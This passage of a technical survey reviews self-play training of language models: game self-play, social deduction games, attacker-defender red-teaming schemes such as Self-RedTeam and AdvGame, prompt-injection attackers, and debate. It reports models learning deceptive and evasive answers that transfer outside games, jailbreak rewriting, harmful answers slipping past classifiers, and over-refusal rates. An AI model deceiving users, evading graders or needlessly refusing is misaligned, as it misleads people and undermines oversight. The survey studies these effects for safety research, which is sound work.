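The other methods differ in which parts stay fixed during training. In Propose, Solve, Verify, the verifier and the proposer's weights are fixed, and only the proposer's prompt and the solver change. In the coding version of CompassPlay, the 32 reference problems are fixed, but the gradient that rewards the proposer changes with the solver. In Tool-R0, the answer to each problem is fixed when the proposer writes the problem, but the current solver's agreement determines which problems are kept. R-Zero always selects answers by majority vote, but the vote changes with the solver, so an answer marked wrong in one iteration can be marked right in the next,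 and even the solver has no target that can be specified before training.

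## Language models trained by playing games against themselves

The rules of a game determine who has won, so grading is reliable without a proposer that writes problems with dependable answers. However, a good move in poker, unlike a correct answer in Absolute Zero, may be good only against certain opponents.

### How a game becomes training data

A program first describes the state of the game, such as the board or a player's cards and the bets so far, in text. The model replies with its reasoning and a move in a set format. The program extracts the move, updates the game and writes the next player's prompt. If the game has hidden information, each player's prompt includes only what that player may see. In Kuhn Poker, for example, two players each get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king, and the third card stays face down. A player with the queen knows that the opponent has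 the jack or the king, but not which.

Each reply counts as one action, and a two-player game produces two sequences of prompts and replies. In the simplest version, the only reward comes at the end: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Each of a player's turns gets that player's final score. Training therefore reinforces a blunder in a game the player wins along with the good moves, and the difference between them shows up in the training signal only over many games.

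*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used an early form of this method, called SPAG. In its game, Adversarial Taboo, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly. The attacker may discuss related topics but not say the word. The defender wins by announcing a correct guess and loses by guessing wrongly or saying the word unknowingly.

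Cheng and colleagues used two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. Neither reliably followed the rules, so the researchers first trained them to imitate games played by GPT-4. Each model then played against a copy of itself, with target words from a 50,000-word vocabulary, and trained on the stored games. They report that scores on a broad range of reasoning benchmarks kept improving over three rounds of this process. The benchmarks don't measure whether practice at luring an opponent into a mistake made the models more manipulative outside the game.

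### One model in both seats

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, replaced the stored games with fresh ones at every update. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources they value differently. One set of weights played both sides, and the prompt specified which side to play. Training lasted 400 updates and used no KL penalty.

Many games favour one seat. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average of the score for each game $G$ and seat $p$, and subtract it from the player's final score $R_p$ to get the advantage $A$:

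$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,p}+0.05\,R_p,\qquad A=R_p-b_{G,p}$$

By the end of training, the first player was winning 62.4% of self-play games. Ignoring draws, that gives the first player an average score of about 0.25 and the second player about −0.25. The average over both players is always zero, so a single shared baseline would credit the first player's moves with the benefit of going first. With a separate baseline for each player, a win counts as 0.75 for the first player and 1.25 for the second. Separate baselines make the updates from individual batches less noisy without changing their average direction.

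Without the separate baselines, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, often leaving only a move such as "bet", and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. The game's score did not directly reward reasoning, so the model could stop reasoning and still play.

### What transfers to reasoning benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

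| Model | Before training | Imitation | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gain for Qwen3-4B-Base held up across three random seeds, and doubling the number of games used for imitation did not close the gap. However, the three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two already post-trained models gained about 2 or less. Some of the base models' gains may therefore reflect general habits of reasoning and answering that the post-trained models already had.

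Ordinary reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.0, slightly higher than training on games did. Adding SPIRAL afterwards raised it to 47.9. On this evidence, games can improve a model already trained on mathematics, but games alone are no better than mathematics training.

To explain the transfer, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for recurring patterns of reasoning. In samples from late in the model's training, GPT-4.1 identified case-by-case analysis in 72% of the poker games and 71% of the mathematics solutions, and expected-value calculations in 78% and 28%. The similar rates of case-by-case analysis fit the idea that the model learned general methods from the games, but they do not show that the games taught it the methods it used in mathematics.

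*Stratagem* (2026) questions whether winning teaches general reasoning, because a reward for the final result reinforces a trick that works in only one game as much as a method that would work elsewhere. It therefore gives more weight to games whose reasoning seems likely to transfer, and reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and coding after training on three text games.

### Cooperative games and credit for each turn

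*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added a cooperative game, a small version of Hanabi. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about which to play. Both players earn a point for each card successfully played.

These intermediate points let MARSHAL credit each turn separately. It adds up the rewards from each turn to the end of the game, then subtracts the average for that seat to get the turn's advantage. Suppose a player's four turns bring rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. The totals from each turn onwards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so if the average is 1, the advantages are 1, 0, 0 and −1. Under whole-game credit, all four turns would have the same advantage. Removing turn-level credit lowered many scores, though it improved some. Removing the seat-specific averages also lowered many scores, but the effect was mild for the model trained only on Hanabi, where both seats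 earn similar rewards.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and the small Hanabi. Its normalised score rose by 28.7 percentage points on Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game, and by 22.9 on a harder version of Hanabi, neither of which was in its training. They also tested its reasoning alone and inside two systems of several interacting models:

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | SPIRAL | MARSHAL |
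|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60.74 | 63.75 | 62.79 |
| Debate system (MAD) | 72.45 | 73.41 | 75.96 |
| Cooperative system (AutoGen) | 79.14 | 80.05 | 82.15 |

MARSHAL outperforms SPIRAL only when several models work together. Its largest gain on a single benchmark, 10 points on the AIME mathematics competition, amounts to three more correct answers out of 30.

### Generating more games

Both groups used only three training games. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 26 more. To protect the reward from faulty code, the researchers fixed the parts of each program that assign scores and control hidden information, and the language model supplied only the rules for legal moves, state changes and winning. A second model then independently implemented the same written rules, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions ever produced different outcomes.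 With the three SPIRAL games and variations in rules, size and notation, the collection had 336 variants.

With so many variants, each is played too few times to give a reliable running average. GameSmith's baseline, CRAB, therefore combines the average score from other recent plays of the same game with a score predicted from the game's rules and size. With five plays per game, the two get equal weight. For example, if the other four plays averaged 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. CRAB also subtracts an estimate of how favourable the current position is.

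Training had two stages. The model first imitated Qwen3-32B playing the games against itself, then trained through its own self-play. The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
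| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 19.4 points, 17 of them from imitation. The teacher's written reasoning was essential, since imitating only the teacher's moves lowered the score to 28.8.

The new games improved transfer. With the same amount of text to imitate, all four models scored 1.9 to 5.2 points higher when trained on the new games than on SPIRAL's three games. Three of the four also did better with the new games than with reasoning problems that were not games, but Mistral-Nemo scored 5.8 points higher with the non-game problems.

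The benefit of the larger collection is less clear for self-play itself. When Li and colleagues used SPIRAL's baseline for both collections, self-play on the three original games added 0.2 to 1.9 points, depending on the model. On the larger collection, it added 0.2 and 1.7 points for the Qwen models and slightly lowered the other two models' scores. CRAB gave better results on the larger collection, but the main comparison does not include CRAB on the three original games. The extra gain from self-play may therefore depend more on the baseline than on the number of games.

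### Games that reward persuasion and concealment

In social deduction games, most players must identify a hidden minority through discussion and voting. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version of *Among Us*, in which crewmates complete tasks while an imposter tries to kill them. After someone finds a body, the players talk and vote on whom to eject.

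Winning or losing gives little information about which remarks helped, so Sarkar and colleagues added two training signals. Crewmates learn to predict the imposter from the discussion, and speakers earn a reward when their message makes other crewmates more certain of the imposter's identity. The researchers measure this by prompting every crewmate before and after each message for the player they would vote for.

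The trained crewmates won twice as often as those trained by standard reinforcement learning, and they made accusations and cited evidence. The reward depends on whether listeners end up suspecting the right player, so a false claim could also earn it. The win rates do not measure how often false claims were rewarded, or whether the models became less honest outside the game.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolves and two other hidden-role games and held out three more. The model first learned to imitate winning turns by stronger models. In the main experiment, it then learned by playing one seat, with frozen copies of itself as teammates and a fixed stronger model, Gemma-3-27B, playing the other side. The reward depended almost entirely on winning or losing.

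| Win rate against Gemma-3-27B | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 33.3% | 56.7% | 81.1% |
| Held-out games | 38.6% | 39.7% | 54.4% |

The table may overstate the gain on held-out games. He and colleagues chose this checkpoint because it did best on those games. With 60 more updates, its win rate on them fell to 44.7%, and a second run of the same length ended at 38.1%. Ten runs with smaller batches averaged 45.8%, so a typical improvement may be closer to 6 points than 15.

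Training taught the majority to share information and vote together, sometimes crudely. In one game of Werewolves, three villagers repeated a fourth's accusation word for word, even though it mentioned one of the three by name, and all four voted out a werewolf. Reinforcement learning raised the majority's win rate from 40.8% to 57.2% against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had not played against in training. The hidden side's win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen, which suggests that the model had learned deceptions suited to one opponent.

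*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) uses separate rewards for inferring what others know and for influencing them. According to He and colleagues' description of the paper, rewarding only wins did not reliably teach social deduction. He and colleagues' own results suggest that it can work, at least after a model has been trained to imitate strong players.

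### Lying inside and outside the game

He and colleagues also measured deception. In the games, the share of hidden players' speeches that accused someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22% after imitation to 34% after 180 updates and 40% after 240. Outright statements of known falsehoods fell from 13% to 8% and then 7%, excluding one game that practically requires them. The players made fewer claims that the public record could disprove and more accusations that it could not disprove.

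They then used AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has an incentive to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product. These are the results for 290 conversations:

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

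Partial lies include concealment and evasive answers. Reinforcement learning reduced outright falsehoods, but evasive answers replaced them, and truthful answers did not become significantly more common. The proportions shifted in the same way inside and outside the games, so the habit of evasion may have transferred. However, language models played the other person and judged the answers, with no human evaluation. The opponents in training were also frozen, so the result doesn't show whether a changing opponent makes a model more or less honest.

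Liu and colleagues tested SPIRAL on a held-out game called Truth and Deception, in which one player tries to mislead the other. The win rate rose from 49.6% to 84.0%, but they did not test for lying outside games. The main evaluations of MARSHAL and GameSmith cover games and reasoning but do not measure honesty.

### Does the opponent have to change?

Liu and colleagues compared self-play on Kuhn Poker with training against fixed models. Self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average reasoning score from 34.0 to 43.4. Training against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite left it at 33.4, and training against Mistral-Small-3 lowered it to 29.6. The researchers attribute the difference to the changing level of challenge in self-play, and argue that a model can learn to exploit a fixed opponent without improving more generally.

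But the fixed opponents were also badly matched to the learner. After 16 updates, the model trained against Gemini still had a 0% win rate, so its rewards gave it little to learn from. The self-play model won about half its games against its own version from 16 updates earlier. Its average win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 12.5% to 67.4%, which is better evidence of progress, because a policy that only cycled through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, could also win half its games against an earlier version.

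Yuan and colleagues also found that training against fixed experts transferred poorly. On tic-tac-toe, a model trained this way scored 88.0 when moving first, compared with 75.3 for the self-play model, but on Connect Four it scored 20.4, compared with 30.7. The version trained on poker scored zero on every other game. The zeros may reflect a general breakdown of the model as well as overfitting to one opponent.

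He and colleagues found the opposite. Self-play and single-seat training against the fixed opponent both reached about 68% on the training games after 40 updates. Near update 90, the self-play model collapsed and began producing replies that ran to the length limit, and a restart did not fix this. Single-seat training continued to improve. The model already won 57% of its games against the fixed opponent before reinforcement learning began, so it had both wins and losses to learn from. This may explain much of the disagreement with SPIRAL, though the games and training methods also differ.

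Training on a wider variety of games can help even when no opponent responds to the learner. In GameSmith's imitation stage, Li and colleagues increased the number of game families from 4 to 23 while keeping the number of recorded games constant, which raised the average reasoning score from 59.1 to 63.5. Variety helped less in SPIRAL's self-play, where the score was 43.4 with poker alone and 44.5 with all three games.

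Self-play is thus a convenient source of well-matched opponents, but these experiments do not show that the opponents must adapt to the learner. One could test this by saving many versions of a model from a self-play run and training a fresh model against them in order of strength. If the fresh model did as well as the original, a varied and suitably difficult set of opponents would be enough.

### Fixed rules and changing opponents

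In SPIRAL, MARSHAL and GameSmith's self-play stage, the opponent shares the learner's weights, so it changes with every update. In SPAG, it changes between rounds. The rules and scoring stay fixed in all four. The running averages used as baselines change, but they do not affect what counts as winning.

The equilibria of the two-player zero-sum games are therefore fixed before training starts. In tic-tac-toe, perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. In Kuhn Poker, the second player at equilibrium bluffs with a jack a third of the time after the first player checks, so an equilibrium strategy can include deception. The cooperative game in MARSHAL also has fixed scoring, but its players may settle on different conventions for giving hints.

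The main experiment by He and colleagues freezes the teammates, opponents and reference model, so the learner has a fixed target, which is a best response to Gemma-3-27B and one particular set of teammates.

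## Training attackers and defenders together for safety

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Safety training often uses a fixed set of attacks, and a language model can learn to resist those while remaining vulnerable to new ones. Several groups have therefore trained an attacker alongside the defender. No fixed rule determines which side won, so the reward again depends on a model that judges the answers.

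### One round of Self-RedTeam

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one set of weights plays both roles. A round has five steps:

1. The training program draws a seed request from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset. Half the seeds are harmful, and half are benign requests that resemble harmful ones.
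2. The attacker rewrites the seed. It disguises a harmful request while keeping its intent, or makes a benign one look suspicious while keeping it harmless. Half of all seeds skip this step and reach the defender unchanged.
3. The defender answers.
4. A classifier, WildGuard, decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
5. Both roles receive rewards, and an update changes the shared weights.

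Each role reasons in private before it writes, and neither the opponent nor the classifier sees this reasoning.

The defender's main reward has two terms, one for giving a harmless answer and one for refusing exactly when the request is harmful. The attacker gets the same amounts with the opposite sign. If each term is worth 1 point, the defender's rewards are:

| Request | Answer | Harm term | Refusal term | Total |
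|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign | Harmless and helpful | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Benign | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Benign | Harmful | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If every request were harmful, a defender that refused everything would earn the maximum of 2. With equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, it averages 1, while a defender that can tell them apart still averages 2. An attacker could upset this balance by turning benign seeds into harmful requests, so it also earns a reward for keeping each request in its original category. A final term rewards both roles for using the required format.

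The attacker's and defender's rewards have different averages and spreads, so the training program normalises them separately. Liu and colleagues found this critical for training one model on opposing rewards.

### A guarantee at equilibrium

The paper's theorem concerns a simpler game. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and the attacker tries to make that reward as low as possible. At any Nash equilibrium, according to the theorem, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof is by contradiction:

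1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt.
2. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium reward is −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would earn at least 0. The original defender could therefore gain by switching, which cannot happen at an equilibrium.

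The last step requires refusals to score at least zero. That assumption also makes the guarantee rather weak, because the theorem can then hold for a useless defender that always refuses. If the attacker has some prompt to which no safe answer scores above zero, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker always sends that prompt and the defender always refuses.

The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Language models usually sample their answers, and in that case the proof shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least zero. Suppose a safe answer to some prompt scores 0.5 and an unsafe one scores −1. A defender that answers safely two thirds of the time averages exactly zero. If the attacker's equilibrium payoff is also zero, the attacker gains nothing by sending that prompt, so the defender can still give unsafe answers at equilibrium.

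The safety guarantee also depends on the classifier grading answers correctly. The theorem limits only the answers that the classifier scores as unsafe, so a harmful answer that the classifier accepts counts as safe.

Training must also reach the equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee this, and the section on cycling gives reasons to doubt it. Liu and colleagues find it encouraging that the share of the defender's answers that were harmless approached 100% during training. Yet their trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still gave harmful answers to 37% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak. That figure would be zero at the theorem's equilibrium with an accurate classifier.

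### How the real rewards depart from the theorem

The game that Self-RedTeam trains on is not zero-sum, because the rewards for format and for keeping the request's category do not cancel between the players. Liu and colleagues respond that the players are in a zero-sum game restricted to permitted policies, with the extra rewards acting as penalties for breaking the restrictions. With large enough penalties, the result approaches the equilibrium of the restricted game.

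They say the theorem then applies unchanged, but the proof needs a small repair. Step 3 uses a defender that refuses everything, and one of the constraints forbids the defender to refuse benign requests. A defender that refuses only harmful requests and answers the others safely would work instead, provided the model can represent one.

The rewards for harm and refusal do not quite fit the theorem either. With equal weights, a harmful answer to a benign request earns 0, the same as a refusal. So if the classifier mislabels a disguised harmful request as benign, the reward doesn't favor refusing over complying.

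Finite penalties may not enforce the constraints. When Liu and colleagues trained the attacker against a frozen defender, the share of rewrites that kept the seed's category fell to about 60%. The formal argument also leaves out the KL penalty and an extra fine-tuning loss, both of which pull the model away from the policy it would learn from the game alone.

### Learning opponents and frozen ones

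Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on three sizes of Qwen2.5, on Llama-3.1-8B and on a version of that Llama model with its safety training largely removed. They used 11 fixed benchmarks and three attack methods that adapt to the model, for 14 evaluations in total. The reported improvement of up to 95% is a relative reduction from a low starting rate. On one set of plain harmful requests, Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

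Training on the game alone made the models worse at conversation. The largest Qwen model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding supervised fine-tuning on answers from the original model raised the win rate to 38.1%, but also raised the success rate of WildJailbreak's disguised attacks from 27.2% to 37.2%.

The defender-only baseline learned from a fixed set of requests. The table compares it with self-play on WildJailbreak, with the extra fine-tuning in both cases:

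| Model | Attack success: original | Defender only | Self-play | Benign requests answered: original | Defender only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 98.4% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
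| Llama, safety removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 99.2% | 89.4% | 80.6% |

Self-play made every model harder to attack but also more likely to refuse benign requests, slightly for some models and considerably for others. WildJailbreak also supplied the training seeds, and self-play's advantage over defender-only training didn't extend to DAN, a collection of attacks that ask the model to adopt an unrestricted persona. Self-play did slightly worse on DAN for four of the five models.

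The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of an adapting attacker. The defender-only models seem to have trained only on the plain requests, not rewritten ones, and self-play provided 50% more training samples. A better control would have been to train the defender against an attacker that rewrote requests but never learned.

Private reasoning greatly reduced over-refusal in Llama. Without the extra fine-tuning, the self-play model answered 85.2% of disguised benign requests when it reasoned first and 52.8% when it did not. For the largest Qwen model, the figures were 95.5% and 94.8%.

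Attacks that adapt to the finished model remained effective. PAIR, which repeatedly revises a prompt based on the model's answers, succeeded against the largest Qwen model 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

### Whether a learning defender keeps attacks varied

The attacker-only runs provide the closest available comparison between a learning opponent and a frozen one. Against the frozen defender, the attacks came to resemble one another. When GPT-4o sorted about 250 late attacks from each method into 35 published strategies, it put 86.3% of the attacker-only attacks in a single category, while the largest category in self-play held 29.8%. Liu and colleagues also report that self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse, measured by similarity in meaning. When they counted only rewrites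 of benign requests, the gap in strategies was smaller, with variety equivalent to about 4.9 equally common strategies in self-play and 3.3 in the attacker-only runs.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, ran a similar comparison with separate models, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker and a smaller Phi-4 defender. Diversity is the average distance between numerical representations of attacks on the same request, relative to the untrained attacker. After 12 iterations, diversity was 0.891 with a learning defender and 0.496 with a frozen one. The earlier *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reported three runs with the same pair in which the attacks became less diverse even though both models were learning.

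Tava concludes that updating the defender delays the narrowing but does not prevent it. With or without these updates, attacks close to earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks close to earlier failures, so rewarding only success keeps reinforcing the same region of attacks. Each condition had only one run, so the size of the delay is uncertain. The training method and rewards also differed from Self-RedTeam's, but the result leaves open whether the variety in Self-RedTeam's 200-step runs would last.

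### When one model is both attacker and defender

When the attacker and defender share weights, habits from one role can carry over to the other. Llama-3.1-8B's attacker refused to write 25.3% of the requested attacks in samples taken between steps 100 and 200. The version with its safety training removed refused 7.2%, and none of the Qwen attackers refused more than about 0.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute the refusals to the original Llama model's strong tendency to refuse. The defender still improved, though it presumably trained against fewer useful attacks.

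The attacker's skill can also remain in the defender. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) that a model able to write harmful attacks under the right prompt is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Whether it is unsafe in practice depends on how easily a user can get it to act as the attacker. Liu and colleagues treat this as a risk and suggest that developers add instructions against the attacker's prompt format and monitor the model with a separate classifier.

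The two roles' updates may also cancel each other. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured both roles' gradients on the shared weights of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Over 500 episodes, the average cosine between them was −0.008, where −1 would mean opposite directions. The conflict was statistically clear, but applying both updates together removed only 0.9% of the squared size of their sum. Direct cancellation was therefore a minor problem at that checkpoint, although a nearly perpendicular update can still change how the other role behaves.

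*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also trains one policy on both rewards, with a setting that balances the two roles. An external judge scores the severity of any violation in each answer from 1 to 5.

### AdvGame uses separate models and different rewards

In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues gave the attacker and defender separate weights. They also rejected the zero-sum reward, because an attacker that wins whenever the defender gives a bad answer can win by provoking gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. AdvGame's attacker instead tries to make the defender mistake harmful requests for benign ones, or benign requests for harmful ones. It wins on a harmful seed if the defender complies, and on a benign seed if the defender steers away from the request.

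For each seed, the attacker writes two versions and the defender answers each version twice. A judge model picks the better of the two answers to each version, then decides which version was the more successful attack. An attack that changes the seed's meaning cannot beat one that preserves it. The attacker and defender both learn from these comparisons through a form of DPO. The training text comes from models whose weights are running averages of recent weights, which keeps the attacker and defender from reacting too strongly to each other's latest changes.

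These are attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame without averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| AdvGame with a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

The Self-RedTeam comparison lacked a control with a fixed attacker, which learns the output format but not how to succeed. With this control, most of the benefit remained. On WildJailbreak, training with the fixed attacker lowered attack success by 53 points, and letting the attacker learn to succeed lowered it by another 8. The averaged weights mattered much more.

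The GRPO version of AdvGame, which Paulus and colleagues describe as the closest to Self-RedTeam, loses much of AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam. That lead is therefore weak evidence against shared weights or zero-sum rewards. Defenders trained with AdvGame also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's benign requests than those trained with Self-RedTeam. Qwen answered 94.4% after AdvGame and 98.4% after Self-RedTeam, while Llama answered 69.9% and 72.8%.

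OpenAI has trained separate attackers and defenders on a far larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that specialises in prompt injection, which uses instructions hidden in material such as a web page to take control of a model. The attacker trains against a varied population of defenders that are also learning, so that it doesn't just exploit one defender's quirks. A defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and completing its original task, and an attack that breaks the scenario's rules earns nothing. OpenAI then used the attacker to write training prompts for GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 the company's model most robust to prompt injection so far, but say robustness is far from solved.

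### WaltzRL replaces the attacker with an adviser

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets up a cooperative game instead. In WaltzRL, a conversation agent drafts an answer and a feedback agent decides whether it is unsafe or needlessly unhelpful. If so, the feedback agent suggests a change and the conversation agent revises it. The attacks come from a fixed dataset. Developers deploy both agents together, so an attack has to get past both.

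The conversation agent earns 1 for an answer that is safe and doesn't refuse needlessly, and 0 otherwise. The main part of the feedback agent's reward is the resulting improvement:

$$R_{\text{feedback}}=R_{\text{conversation}}(\text{revised answer})-R_{\text{conversation}}(\text{first answer})$$

The feedback agent receives a reward of 1 if its advice repairs a bad answer, −1 if the advice spoils a good one, and 0 if it changes nothing. This reward applies only if the agent classified the first answer correctly. As the conversation agent improves, fewer first answers need repair, so the feedback agent has fewer chances to get a positive reward.

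Starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues compared average rates over three sets of attacks and two sets of benign requests:

| Method | Attack success | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on one model | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| WaltzRL with a frozen conversation agent | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Training both agents instead of freezing the conversation agent changed attack success only slightly but almost halved needless refusals. However, the frozen agent had only the safety training that Llama-3.1-8B came with, so the comparison doesn't show that the two agents had to adapt to each other. One could test this by training the conversation agent alone, freezing it, and then training an adviser for it.

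### Gaps in superhuman Go programs

The doubts about graders don't apply to Go, because its rules determine the winner. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, a Go program that learned through self-play. The adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They won by luring it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without computer help.

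An equilibrium player that played each colour equally often would score at least half the points against any opponent. KataGo was therefore far from equilibrium, though it could beat every human. Self-play gave it little practice in positions that a competent player would avoid, and it failed in those positions.

KataGo versions that had trained against the attack remained vulnerable. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably belonged to the same broad class as the original, so the programs had not learned a general defence even against that class.

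The repeated rounds resemble training language models against changing attackers, so the Go result is a reason to test the finished defender against a newly trained attacker. The adaptive tests in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame instead either search for prompts that break the defender or reuse the attacker that trained with it. Language models might generalise from one attack to another better than Go programs do, but they face a much wider range of attacks, and their grader is imperfect.

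### Moving attacks and fixed judges

| Method | Changes during training | Stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One set of weights, and so both the attacks and the answers | Seeds, classifier, reward rules, reference model |
| AdvGame | Separate attacker and defender | Seeds, judge, reference models |
| WaltzRL | Conversation agent and feedback agent | User requests, judge, reference models |

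In Self-RedTeam, the defender sees the attack before it answers, and the classifier scores the answer by the same rule regardless of who wrote the request. A defender that could choose its answer to every request separately would therefore have one policy that is best against every attacker. In the earlier example, by contrast, the defender had to prepare in advance for one of the attacker's two tricks. The best policy for Self-RedTeam's attacker still depends on the defender's current weaknesses.

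Paulus and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that AdvGame has a single equilibrium. Their derivation lets the defender's answer depend on the original seed, which a real defender doesn't have access to. If the attacker can turn a harmful seed and a benign one into the same prompt, the defender's best answer depends on how often the attacker does each, so that answer changes with the attacker's strategy.

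Like the solver in Absolute Zero, a real defender may forget old answers as it learns new ones. Learning to refuse one disguised request may also make it refuse similar benign ones. Because the attacker chooses which requests the defender trains on, it affects these errors even when the correct answers are fixed.

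## Training models to debate and to convince a verifier

In the red-teaming games, a harmful answer counted as safe if the judge model failed to recognise the harm. Debate gives a second player a reason to point out such mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight, supervision that still works when a model knows more than its supervisor. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and the copy that the judge picks as the winner earns the reward.

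Researchers also use the word "debate" for a cooperative procedure in which several models exchange answers, revise them and take a majority vote to improve accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes this procedure, which has no judge, from debate before a judge. The difference matters because a judge gives the models an incentive to be persuasive.

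### Debating a story the judge cannot read

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave the first evidence that training debaters can help a judge. The debates used questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the parts of it they quoted.

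The debaters wrote opening speeches without seeing each other's, then each wrote a reply. As the judge, Arnesen and colleagues used a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human judgments of earlier debates. Before fine-tuning, the model judged a lone advocate correct 72% of the time, although the advocate was right only half the time.

The debater, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. It then learned from self-play:

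1. Two copies of the model debate a question, and the training program picks one side to learn from.
2. Whenever that side speaks, the program samples two speeches and continues the debate from both. Two turns therefore lead to four endings.
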